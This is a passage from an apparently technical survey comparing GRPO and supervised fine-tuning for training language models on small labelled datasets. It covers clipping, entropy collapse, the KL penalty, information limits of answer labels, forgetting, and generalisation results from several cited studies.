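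Rane and colleagues stress that clipping puts no hard bound on how far the policy moves. A single optimiser step can move a token's probability ratio from 1.1 to 1.5 before the clip takes effect. Because all tokens share the same weights, updates for other tokens also keep changing the probability of a token that has reached its limit. In their runs, GRPO with two rollouts per prompt ended up much further from the rollout policy than PPO did, although both used clipping. The two setups also differed in other ways, such as PPO's use of a critic. Replacing the clip with a smoother cut-off did not consistently reduce GRPO's drift.

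Clipping has no effect if the trainer makes only one update per batch, because $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ are still the same policy when the gradient is computed, so every ratio is exactly 1 and lies inside the limits. The gradient of the ratio is then $\nabla_\theta\,\rho = \rho\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and the gradient of the policy term reduces to the plain gradient worked out for the pencil problem. DeepSeek made a single update per batch in the GRPO runs of *DeepSeekMath*, so the clip in its published objective had no effect in those runs.

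Other trainers split each batch of rollouts across several updates. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of that name, sampled 16 rollouts for each of 512 prompts and made 16 updates from them. Only the first update used ratios of exactly 1.

When a batch is split across several updates, clipping probably happens more often if there are few prompts. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, filled each batch with 128 copies of one problem, sampled eight rollouts per copy and made eight updates. Every update changed the probabilities of the tokens in the rest of the batch. This effect would have been less direct with 128 different problems. Wang and colleagues did not try a run without clipping, so how much clipping mattered is unknown. Making one update per batch avoids the issue but requires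 more rollouts for the same number of updates.

### Rare tokens and entropy collapse

A 20% clipping limit in both directions restricts increases in probability much more for rare tokens than for common ones. *DAPO* compares a token with a probability of 0.9 to one with a probability of 0.01. The common token's upper limit is 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never stops its rise. The batch stops reinforcing the rare token once its probability reaches 0.012. Suppose the model usually opens a problem with a method that fails and tries a better one 1% of the time. Clipping slows the growth of the better method, but it wouldn't stop a common opening that works from rising to near certainty.

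This imbalance contributes to entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

Entropy is 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely, 0.33 when their probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, and 0.06 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. In DAPO's early GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and the rollouts in some groups became nearly identical, so GRPO had little to compare.

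DAPO's remedy, called Clip-Higher, raises the upper limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The rare token can now rise to 0.0128 instead of 0.012. This small difference compounds because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is reset with each new batch. A token that rises by exactly the limit each time needs 22 batches to get from 0.01 to above one half with a limit of 0.2, and 16 with a limit of 0.28. DAPO leaves the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let training push rare tokens down to zero.

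DAPO trained Qwen2.5-32B on 17,000 problems. Clip-Higher kept entropy higher and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 36% to 38%. All of DAPO's changes together raised it from 30% to 50%, so Clip-Higher accounts for a small part of the improvement.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the two limits have opposite effects on entropy. Language models usually strongly favour one next token. When Park and colleagues began training Qwen2.5-3B on grade-school problems, one token had a probability of at least 0.7 at 88% of positions, and after 360 steps the share was 97%. The tokens that hit a limit are therefore mostly rare ones. Making rare tokens more likely spreads the probability out and raises entropy, so the upper limit lowers entropy by restricting those increases. The lower limit raises entropy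 by stopping rare tokens from becoming even less likely. In a controlled test of a single update, the upper limit's effect was about three times as large as the lower limit's. With symmetric limits of 0.2, entropy fell even when the rewards were random and unrelated to the answers.

The same paper then reports training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with one clipping limit removed at a time, using three runs per setting. Without the upper limit, average pass@32 over four mathematics benchmarks rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, while average single-attempt accuracy barely changed, from 38.0% to 38.2%. Removing the lower limit reduced both, to 50.2% and 35.6%. The upper limit therefore seems to affect the variety of solutions more than single-attempt accuracy. Variety is especially useful when prompts are scarce, because GRPO can learn from a hard prompt only if at least one rollout in the group solves it.

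There is no settled value for the upper limit. Liu and colleagues found that a higher one helped instruction-tuned models explore, and that small models improved steadily as it rose. *TEMPO* (2026), a method for testing forecasting models on past events, uses an upper limit of 1.0, which lets a token's probability double, and a lower limit of only 0.1. But correct rewards reduce entropy by themselves, because they suppress wrong lines of reasoning. In Park and colleagues' runs with real rewards, entropy fell even without an upper limit, but more slowly.

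### How the KL penalty works

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy and the reference model is the average log-ratio of their probabilities over responses that the policy writes:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. Nobody can compute it exactly, as that would take a sum over every possible response, so GRPO estimates it at each sampled token. Let $u = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$ be the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. Papers often call this ratio $r$, a letter already taken by the reward. The estimate is

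$$k = u - \log u - 1$$

If the reference model gives a token a probability of 0.2 and training has raised it to 0.4, then $u = 0.5$ and $k = 0.5 + 0.693 - 1 = 0.193$. If training has lowered it from 0.4 to 0.2, then $u = 2$ and $k = 2 - 0.693 - 1 = 0.307$. The plain log-ratio would be +0.693 in the first case and −0.693 in the second, so its sign varies from token to token. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that both estimates have the correct average when the rollouts come from the current policy, but GRPO's estimate, $k$, is never negative and has less variance.

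Differentiating the penalty shows how strong it is. Since $\nabla_\theta u = -u\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, the gradient of $k$ is $(1-u)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. For a token that clipping has not silenced, and with a single update per batch, the total weight on $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is

$$A - \beta(1-u)$$

With *DeepSeekMath*'s coefficient of $\beta = 0.04$, the token whose probability rose from 0.2 to 0.4 has its weight reduced by 0.02, which is 2% of an advantage of +1. The reduction can never exceed $\beta$, however far a token's probability rises, but the increase for a token whose probability falls has no upper limit. A token that fell from 0.4 to 0.04 has $u = 10$, and its weight increases by 0.36 whenever the model samples it. The penalty therefore works mainly by stopping tokens that the reference model favoured from becoming very unlikely.

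Averaging over the policy's choices of next token makes the same point. The term with the 1 averages to zero, as any constant baseline does, and the rest becomes

$$-\sum_v \pi_\theta(v)\,\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v)}{\pi_\theta(v)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v) = -\sum_v \pi_{\text{ref}}(v)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(v)$$

This is the gradient of an SFT loss whose targets are the reference model's own next tokens. It differs from the gradient of the KL divergence defined above, although $k$ estimates that divergence's value correctly. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) documents this mismatch and tests its consequences.

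The older alternative puts the penalty inside the reward. Shen and colleagues describe how PPO does this when it trains assistants on human preferences. The trainer subtracts $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward at each token, using a value calculated when the model writes the rollout and then held fixed, so the penalty affects the policy only through the advantages. DeepSeek moved the penalty into the loss to keep the calculation of advantages simple. Keeping the penalty out of the reward is especially useful in GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. If eight correct rollouts had rewards of 1 minus slightly different penalties, dividing by their tiny standard deviation would make the resulting advantages about as large as those between correct and incorrect rollouts.

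Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH with several combinations of KL estimator and position of the penalty. The plain log-ratio inside the reward has the correct gradient, and it gave better models on both mathematics and science questions outside the training data. GRPO's combination was stable despite its biased gradient, but moving its estimator into the reward made training collapse. These runs used leave-one-out advantages that weren't divided by the standard deviation, so they don't show which position is best for GRPO itself.

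Two properties of the loss version of the KL penalty matter for small datasets. First, the policy equals the reference model at the start of training, so $u = 1$ everywhere and the penalty has no gradient until the policy drifts. Second, the penalty still applies when every rollout in a group gets the same reward and the advantages are zero. A model that has solved nearly all of its hundred prompts therefore gets most of its gradient from the few groups with a wrong rollout and from the KL term, which pulls it back towards the reference model.

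### Removing loss terms on a single problem

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test with very little data. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on one algebra problem and switched the parts of the loss on and off. Every run below that used the policy loss had the problem and its answer label, but no written solution. Scores are for MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Terms in the loss | MATH500 |
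|---|---|
| None | 39.8% |
| Weight decay and KL penalty, no policy loss | 39.0% |
| Policy loss only | 71.8% |
| Policy loss, weight decay | 71.4% |
| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty | 70.8% |
| Policy loss, weight decay, KL penalty, entropy bonus | 74.8% |
| Policy loss, entropy bonus | 75.6% |

Weight decay steadily shrinks the model's weights towards zero, and the entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over more tokens. The policy loss produced nearly all of the improvement. Adding weight decay lowered the score by two problems out of 500, and adding the KL penalty lowered it by three more. Both changes are too small to distinguish from sampling error, which is about two percentage points for a score near 72%. Wang and colleagues also reported each run's best checkpoint, so luck raises every score somewhat. The run with no loss terms should have left the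 model unchanged, yet it scored 39.8%, against 36.0% for the base model in their main results.

The ablation is weaker evidence against the KL penalty than it looks, because the coefficient was only 0.001. At that setting the penalty can reduce the weight on a token by at most 0.001, while advantages are typically around 1. A penalty this weak had no visible effect on mathematics scores, but a coefficient of 0.04 might have had one. Reporting the best checkpoint would also hide any benefit that appears only late in training, when a run without the penalty might deteriorate.

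Adding the entropy bonus to the other terms had a larger effect, raising the score by 4.0 points. Without the bonus, test scores rose little after step 150, about when the model had mastered its one problem. Tripling the bonus coefficient from 0.001 to 0.003, however, lowered the score to 73.6%. The gain may be specific to this setup. *DyJR* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 14,000 problems, without a KL penalty and with DAPO's upper limit of 0.28. The average over six benchmarks was 29.7% with an entropy bonus and 29.8% without one. The bonus also helped Wang and colleagues' model without the answer label. In a run on the same single problem with the entropy bonus as the only loss term, and so no reward, MATH500 rose to 63.4%.

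### Other abilities and long runs

Many recent recipes leave out the KL penalty. *DAPO* argues that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point, so there is no reason to restrain it. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) drops the penalty for simplicity and to save the memory a reference model would use. *iGRPO* (2026) varied the penalty's coefficient, found only marginal gains and recommends setting it to zero. In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), the penalty made no noticeable difference to success during training.

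Those results concern the task in training. A team that fine-tunes a general assistant on a hundred company-specific prompts also needs it to keep its other abilities, and task scores don't measure that. *RL's Razor* (2025) found that the KL divergence from the base model, measured on the new task, reliably predicts how much a model forgets. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that removing the penalty raises this risk, but it also identifies a cost of keeping it. Write $p$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for the success rates of the policy and the reference model on a prompt, and let + and − mark each model's distribution over correct and wrong responses. The divergence in the direction that GRPO's gradient follows splits into three parts:

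$$\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta) = \text{KL}(p_{\text{ref}}\|p) + p_{\text{ref}}\,\text{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^+_\theta) + (1-p_{\text{ref}})\,\text{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\|\pi^-_\theta)$$

The part of the KL penalty that depends on success rates penalises the policy for becoming more accurate than the reference model, and the part that depends on wrong responses penalises it for changing its mistakes. Neither part preserves anything useful, so the paper proposes penalising only changes in the mix of correct responses. It reports a better balance between learning and retention.

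At common coefficients the cost in accuracy should be small. Take a prompt that the reference model solves 25% of the time, and suppose that training maximises $p - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\|\pi_\theta)$. The best policy changes neither the mix of correct responses nor that of wrong ones, so only the success rates matter, and setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p} - \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p} = \frac{1}{\beta}$$

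The solution is $p = 97.0\%$ for $\beta = 0.04$ and $99.9\%$ for $\beta = 0.001$. This calculation ignores training time, and a penalty can still slow exploration before training reaches that optimum.

The other argument for the penalty is that it stabilises training, which matters when a small dataset means hundreds of passes over the same prompts. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) studies sudden collapse late in long RLVR runs. It describes a KL penalty towards a fixed reference as a common remedy and cites work that links the loss of diversity to continued training on problems the model has already solved. *TEMPO* kept a KL coefficient of 0.05 because early experiments had collapsed onto a narrow set of outputs. Shah and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised asynchronous training, in which the rollouts come from a policy many updates old. In *Target Policy Optimization*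 (2026), GRPO's error grew during training when the reward came only at the end of a response and the objective had no KL term. However, the KL term used in that paper measured distance from the policy that generated the rollouts, so its role was closer to that of clipping.

Two further experiments show that the penalty can't stop harmful updates from making a model worse. *Where to Look* (2026) applied GRPO to a model that SFT had trained to move towards a target viewpoint. The model's success rate fell from 24.8% to 15.0% with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and to 9.4% with 0.01, so the stronger penalty only slowed the decline. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) trained a model on its own outputs in several successive campaigns, and performance collapsed within every one, with or without a KL penalty. The penalty also hindered recovery, because each campaign used the collapsed model from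 the previous one as its reference. When the next campaign started from the best earlier checkpoint instead, it ended with a single-attempt accuracy of 81%, compared with zero when it started from the collapsed model.

None of these stability experiments used a dataset as small as a hundred prompts, so the case for the penalty at that size is extrapolated from other settings. The penalty is easy to try with LoRA, because switching off the added matrices recovers the base model without a second copy of the weights in memory. Tracking the KL divergence is useful even when the penalty's coefficient is zero, because it can warn of forgetting without an extra test set. Saving checkpoints and testing them on held-out problems guards against late collapse, which a penalty may not prevent.

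## Why might a few labels go further with GRPO than with SFT?

GRPO's update rule is the same for a hundred labels as for a million, so the rule alone doesn't explain why GRPO would suit small datasets. Researchers have offered four arguments that it does. Two depend on labels being limited: GRPO can use one label many times, and checking an answer may take less data to learn than producing one. The other two apply to datasets of any size: GRPO changes the model less than SFT does, and it learns rules, whereas SFT memorises examples.

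### One label, many attempts

*Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 100 synthetic counting problems. Each problem gives a range of integers, filters and transforms them, and asks for something like the count or median of what is left, so each label is a single integer. The GRPO run took 300 steps, each with 8 prompts and 8 rollouts per prompt, for a total of 19,200 scored attempts, or 192 per label. On a problem set of mixed difficulty, the attempts came to 23 million tokens of training text.

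Each prompt came up 24 times in that run. SFT could also make 24 passes over a hundred demonstrations, but it would train on the same hundred texts each time. Once the model gives every token of a demonstration a probability near one, the gradient almost vanishes, and further passes mainly make the model more certain of that wording. GRPO's rollouts change as the policy changes. The label "79" is enough to score each attempt at the pencil problem, even if the model multiplies 12 by 7 directly on one pass, splits the 7 boxes into 5 and 2 on the next, and forgets to subtract on a third.

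The scores have to be right for this to work. When Chaudhry replaced the reward with a coin flip and kept everything else the same, accuracy on unseen problems fell from the base model's 67.3% to 47.7%. The correct reward raised it to 78.7%. Chaudhry ran each version once, but the results differ by 31 points, so practice without labels doesn't explain the gain.

Repeated scoring may also help separate the useful parts of a response from the irrelevant ones. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, point out that features that affect the reward correlate with it, while irrelevant ones do not. Over many rollouts, the effects of the useful features accumulate in the update and those of the irrelevant ones cancel out. If half the correct solutions and half the wrong solutions to the pencil problem open with "First", GRPO does not consistently push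 the model towards that word. A single demonstration that opens with "First" contains no evidence that the word is irrelevant, so SFT trains the model to produce it along with the rest of the solution. Several different demonstrations of the same problem would help, but they take several times as much work to write.

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning can also reuse labels, getting just as many scored rollouts as GRPO from the same hundred answer labels, and Chaudhry compared these two methods as well. Reuse is therefore a reason to prefer either method to SFT on a hundred fixed texts. Any reason to prefer GRPO to rejection-sampling fine-tuning has to come from what GRPO gains from wrong rollouts and fresh sampling.

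### How much the rewards can reveal

Information theory puts a limit on the reuse argument. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, a reward of 1 or 0 carries on average

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit at a success rate of 50%, 0.81 bits at 25%, 0.29 at 5% and 0.08 at 1%. Eight rollouts on a prompt that the model solves 5% of the time provide about 2.3 bits in total.

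Thinking Machines derives the limit for policy-gradient methods in general. Let $F$ be the reward function, which the model doesn't know, and let $h$ be the training history so far. The update from one rollout is $g = A\,s$, where $A$ is the advantage and $s = \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$. Writing $I$ for mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another,

$$I(g;F\mid h)\;\le\; I(s,A;F\mid h)\;=\;I(A;F\mid s,h)\;\le\; H(A)$$

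The first step holds because multiplying $A$ by $s$ cannot add information. The second holds because the model generated the rollout without access to $F$, so $s$ provides no information about $F$ beyond what is in the history. The last holds because no quantity can provide more information than its own entropy. An advantage that takes one of $B$ values therefore provides at most $\log_2 B$ bits, regardless of rollout length or model size. If the policy never earns a reward, the advantage is always zero, so its entropy is zero and the model learns nothing. Thinking Machines cautions that the limit may apply only to policy gradients, since a method that also trains the model to predict its environment could extract more information from each rollout.

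Adding up a bit per rollout still overstates what a small dataset can teach, because all 192 rewards for a prompt come from the same answer label. Let $a$ be that label. Whatever the number of rollouts $n$,

$$I(a;\,y_1,r_1,\dots,y_n,r_n\mid x)\;\le\; H(a\mid x)$$

If the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 99, its label contains $\log_2 100 \approx 6.6$ bits. A hundred such labels contain about 664 bits, or 83 bytes, far below the 19,200 bits estimated by counting rollouts. A hundred yes-or-no labels contain at most 100 bits. The pencil problem illustrates this limit. Once a rollout ending in 79 has earned a reward of 1, the rewards for all other rollouts follow from their final numbers, so they reveal nothing more about the correct answer.

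The later rewards are still useful because they show which of the model's own lines of reasoning lead to 79. Collecting this information about the model takes computing time but no more labels. Training can use it to make the model reliably follow a method that it previously followed only occasionally. But training cannot supply a fact or technique that is in neither the label nor the model, so large gains from a few answer labels must draw on what the base model already contains.

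Chaudhry's results fit this account. With 64 attempts per problem, the base model already solved 98% of a hundred test problems, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO made the model more reliable, raising the average accuracy of a single sampled attempt from 42.5% to between 70% and 77%. Part of that gain may not have needed the answer labels, since a reward for stating any explicit final answer, right or wrong, raised sampled accuracy to 60.3%.

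Morris and colleagues show that a large improvement can require very little information. They adapted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by training only 13 numbers, which fixed matrices spread across the model's weights. At 16 bits each, everything the model learned fits into 208 bits. GRPO raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 76% to 91%, while SFT, also training 13 numbers, reached 83%. With 120 numbers, GRPO reached 95% and SFT 84%. SFT needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO, presumably because it was also fitting the wording of the solutions.

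This experiment used all 7,500 GSM8K problems, so it shows that the model needed to store very little, but not that a few labels would have been enough to find the right 13 numbers. The starting score also depends on the evaluation. In another set of results in the same paper, the untrained model scores 88.2% on GSM8K, so some of the 15-point gain probably came from answer format. The results on harder tests are more convincing. After GRPO on about 8,500 difficult problems, a 13-number update raised the MATH500 score from 64.6% to 74.6%.

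Demonstrations contain more information than answer labels, which favours SFT when the base model lacks the skill. According to Thinking Machines, language models usually have a loss of around 1 bit per token on fine-tuning text, so a hundred demonstrations of 6,000 tokens each could take up to 600,000 bits to memorise. Most of those bits describe wording, but if a demonstration contains a tax rule or proof technique that the model has never seen, SFT can teach it. An answer label of 6.6 bits is too small to contain that rule or technique.

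### Verifiers that contain more than one answer

The limit of a few bits per prompt comes from the stored answer, so a verifier that contains more information can provide more training information. For a prompt that asks for a program to find the median of a list, a suite of 20 tests specifies 20 inputs and their correct outputs, which amounts to 20 answer labels. If the verifier returns the number of tests passed, one rollout can provide up to $\log_2 21 \approx 4.4$ bits. If it returns only pass or fail, each rollout provides at most one bit, but the suite isn't exhausted as quickly as a single answer, because a program that fails on lists of even length and one that fails on empty lists reveal different requirements.

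A checker that works on any prompt goes further than a fixed set of labels. In General Points, Lin and colleagues' verifier gives 5 points for a correct equation, 1 point for one that uses the right numbers but misses the target, and negative scores for wrong numbers or illegal syntax. The rules of the game would fit into a few hundred bytes, but the checker can apply them to any number of hands that nobody has solved, so computation replaces labelling.

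A language model that grades answers against a policy document is another rich verifier, since it can use both the document and what it learned in training. But its grades can be wrong, and the extra information doesn't help when they are.

### Learning to check before learning to produce

In many tasks a correct solution is easier to recognise than to find. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) asked in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* whether this explains why reinforcement learning often beats direct training on the same data. They worked mainly with human preferences between pairs of summaries, where the verifier is a reward model that must be learned from the labels.

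Training a reward model on a set of preferences adds no information about human judgement beyond what the preferences contain, and neither does sampling new summaries from the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that learning a reward model first leads to the same policy as training on the preferences directly, if the reward model and the policy can represent the same functions and training finds the exact optimum of each.

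In their experiments, however, online training clearly beat offline training at summarisation, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge. Both versions used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes the preferred response in a pair more likely relative to the rejected one. The offline version trained on the human-labelled pairs. The online version trained a reward model on those same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and ran DPO on the ones the reward model scored highest and lowest. Both started from the same SFT model and took the same number of gradient steps.

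Swamy and colleagues attribute the difference to a gap between generation and verification. In a maze, for example, a learner can work out what counts as success from a few paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, but it needs to see the right direction at every junction to learn the best route directly. If training finds simple functions from fewer examples, a reward model will learn the simple rule first. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among the policies that do well under a simple rule, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

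If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when checking is as hard as producing, and two tests supported this. In the first, the model wrote two-word summaries, which need little planning, and the online version improved the win rate by at most about one percentage point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human reference summary appear in the model's summary in the same order. A verifier needs the reference summary to compute that score, and a model that had the reference could simply copy it. The online version brought no improvement in this test, but a further pass of offline training did, so the model could still improve.

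In principle, the argument applies when data is scarce, since with unlimited preferences direct training would learn the best policy everywhere and the gap should close. Within the range that Swamy and colleagues tested, though, the online version's lead stayed at 10 to 12 points and did not grow as labels became scarcer. They also nearly tripled the number of prompts by having the reward model label extra ones, and the win rate barely moved. The labels, or the reward model learned from them, seem to have been the limit, as the information argument would suggest.

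How far this carries over to GRPO depends on the verifier. When GRPO compares a rollout with a stored answer such as 79, it doesn't learn a verifier, and that comparison can't be used to grade other problems. GRPO still benefits on each training prompt because checking an answer is much easier than producing the worked solution, but it doesn't gain a simple rule that generalises to new prompts. This carries over better when a team trains a grader on a few hundred expert judgements and then runs GRPO on unlabelled prompts.

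### Smaller changes to the model

*RL's Razor* compared how much GRPO and SFT damage a model's other abilities for the same improvement on a new task. Its language experiments trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with the same prompts for both methods. GRPO used a reward of 1 or 0, 64 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. SFT used demonstrations. For mathematics, the researchers sampled up to 16 responses per prompt from DeepSeek-R1 and kept one with the correct answer, which they found for 96% of the prompts. GPT-4o wrote the chemistry solutions. SFT therefore learned from much stronger models, while GRPO used far more computing time to generate rollouts.

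The researchers trained dozens of models with each method and compared the best trade-offs between the new task and six benchmarks of older abilities, such as common-sense reasoning and programming. With GRPO, scores on the older benchmarks stayed almost flat as performance on the new task improved. With SFT they fell, most sharply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with a large loss. Reinforcement learning also changed the model's internal representations less. On random Wikipedia paragraphs, their similarity to the base model's representations was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT, at about the same accuracy on the new task.

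A quadratic function of the KL divergence on the new task explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the language models and 96% in a small image-classification experiment. In the image experiment, a network classified handwritten digits as odd or even, and any even digit counted as a correct label for an even image. SFT trained the network on an arbitrary choice of label, such as 0 for every even digit, while reinforcement learning could settle on whichever correct labels the network was already most likely to give.

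A calculation shows why training on the model's own samples keeps it close to its starting point. Suppose the base model $\pi_0$ solves the pencil problem with probability $p = 0.25$. Among all distributions that contain only correct responses, the closest to $\pi_0$ keeps the correct responses in their existing proportions:

$$q(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{p}\;\text{ for correct } y, \qquad \text{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi_0) = -\ln p \approx 1.39$$

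A policy that always reproduces one particular 30-token demonstration has a divergence of $-\ln 0.5^{30} \approx 20.8$ if each token had a probability of 0.5 under the base model, although it solves the problem no more reliably. The inverse-probability weight that Jiang and colleagues identify in the SFT gradient also suggests that SFT can move a model far from its base policy, since the weight is largest for demonstrations that the model would hardly ever have written. *RL's Razor* proves that a policy gradient converges to the closest perfect policy under assumptions that neural networks do not generally satisfy, so the proof supports the experiments but does not guarantee their result.

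The effect comes from the training text, not from GRPO's objective. When the researchers computed the closest correct labels for the digit task and used them for SFT, the model forgot less than it did with reinforcement learning. SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning also matched that model's trade-off. On the chemistry questions, a method that trained only on the model's own correct rollouts behaved much like GRPO, so learning from failures wasn't the cause.

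Smaller weight changes are a less reliable sign that a model will forget less. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) found that SFT's weight updates are redundant: removing some of them at random hardly affected performance, whereas removing some of reinforcement learning's clearly hurt it. The paper suggests that SFT makes much larger updates, which overwrite what the model learned from reinforcement learning. But in the digit experiment, measures of weight change explained only 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, so it is better to monitor the change in the model's output probabilities.

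The damage from SFT also varies by model. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained three models on written mathematical reasoning and tested them on six benchmarks outside mathematics. The average score rose by 1.7 points for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, fell by 1.4 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and fell by 6.2 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. *RL's Razor* used the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model for its main results, but it found the same trade-off for SFT on chemistry with the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter versions. A team that has to use SFT can limit the damage. In *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning*, a penalty on changes to the most important directions in the weight matrices reduced the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's drop from 1.4 points to 0.7.

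None of these experiments varied the number of labels, and their main finding is about forgetting, not accuracy on the new task. Forgetting may still matter more when labels are scarce, because a hundred examples of one narrow task contain nothing that would restore the other abilities once training has weakened them.

### Memorising examples and learning rules

The best-known argument for reinforcement learning comes from Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B on the card game General Points and on a navigation task that uses street scenes. After an initial SFT stage, they continued from the same checkpoint with either more SFT or reinforcement learning, using equal compute. The reinforcement learning algorithm was PPO, not GRPO. They then tested the models under changed rules. Jacks, queens and kings, which had all counted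 as 10 in training, now counted as 11, 12 and 13, and absolute directions such as "north" became relative ones such as "left". Other tests changed the colour of the cards or moved the routes from New York to other cities.

| What changed at test time | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards given as text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
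| Card values, cards shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, scenes given as text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, scenes shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Colour of the cards | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The two rows for direction words count correct single steps, so even a modest error rate there would make many full routes fail. Reinforcement learning improved every score, while SFT lowered them all. But reinforcement learning gained only 3 to 3.5 points on changed card values, so most of the gap between the methods there comes from SFT getting worse.

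The verifier in these experiments returned text as well as a score, and the model could revise its answer several times. With the same computing budget, reinforcement learning improved the score on changed card values by 6.0 points with ten rounds of verification, but by only 0.5 points with one. Reinforcement learning also failed without the first SFT stage, because the model rambled so much that the verifier could find no answer to reward. After too much SFT, reinforcement learning could not restore performance under the changed rules.

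Lin and colleagues reproduced SFT's collapse and investigated its cause. They trained models to choose moves in Sokoban with the words "up", "down", "left" and "right", then told them to use the numbers 1 to 4 instead. The success rate fell to zero. But when the prompt asked for numbers and the game still accepted only the old words, Qwen2.5-7B succeeded 93% of the time. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it kept answering with the old words despite the new instruction. Because the instruction had been identical in every training example, the model could fit the training data without using it.

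They tried two changes to the training data. The first varied the prompts by replacing the four direction words with random words, which each prompt defined. The second added written reasoning to the demonstrations. The table gives success rates for the Qwen model, which trained only on small grids with one box.

| Training | Familiar puzzles | Moves renamed 1 to 4 | Two boxes | Two boxes, larger grid |
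|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, moves only | 98% | 0% | 35% | 19% |
| SFT, moves only, varied prompts | 91% | 89% | 33% | 9% |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100% | 80% | 57% | 28% |
| SFT, written reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 98% | 58% | 40% |
| GRPO after brief SFT | 90% | 69% | 36% | 10% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed moves but didn't help with harder puzzles. Written reasoning helped with both, and combining the two beat GRPO in every column. Results on General Points were similar, except that with five cards instead of four, GRPO on Llama solved 37% of hands and the best SFT model 23%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, also attributes the difference to the data and proposes filtering SFT's training examples to narrow it.

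The reply refutes the idea that SFT can only memorise, but it doesn't show that SFT makes better use of a given set of labels. The strongest SFT results benefited indirectly from reinforcement learning, because a model already trained that way wrote the reasoning used for SFT. GRPO also needed ten SFT steps on the same kind of reasoning, because the base models rarely earned a reward without them. The Llama model trained with GRPO reached only 43% even on familiar Sokoban puzzles, which suggests a poor training run more than a limit of the method.

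Neither group worked with scarce labels. Lin and colleagues used thousands of examples for each game, and the General Points dataset of Chu and colleagues holds 800,000 demonstrations. A team with a hundred demonstrations can still apply one part of the remedy, rewording the instructions in each prompt, because that takes no expert time. The other part, written reasoning, is harder to get because it has to come from an expert or from a teacher model that can already do the task.

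## Where has GRPO beaten SFT on small datasets?

Predibase, a company that sold fine-tuning as a service, published an early set of tests in February 2025. In *How Reinforcement Learning Beats Supervised Fine-Tuning When Data is Scarce*, Addair and Garg (2025) recommended reinforcement learning if any one of three conditions holds: the team can verify outputs but has no labels, the team has fewer than about 100 labelled examples, or the base model does much better when it reasons before answering. Predibase had a commercial interest in the result because it was recruiting customers for its new GRPO service.

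### Predibase's hundred-example rule

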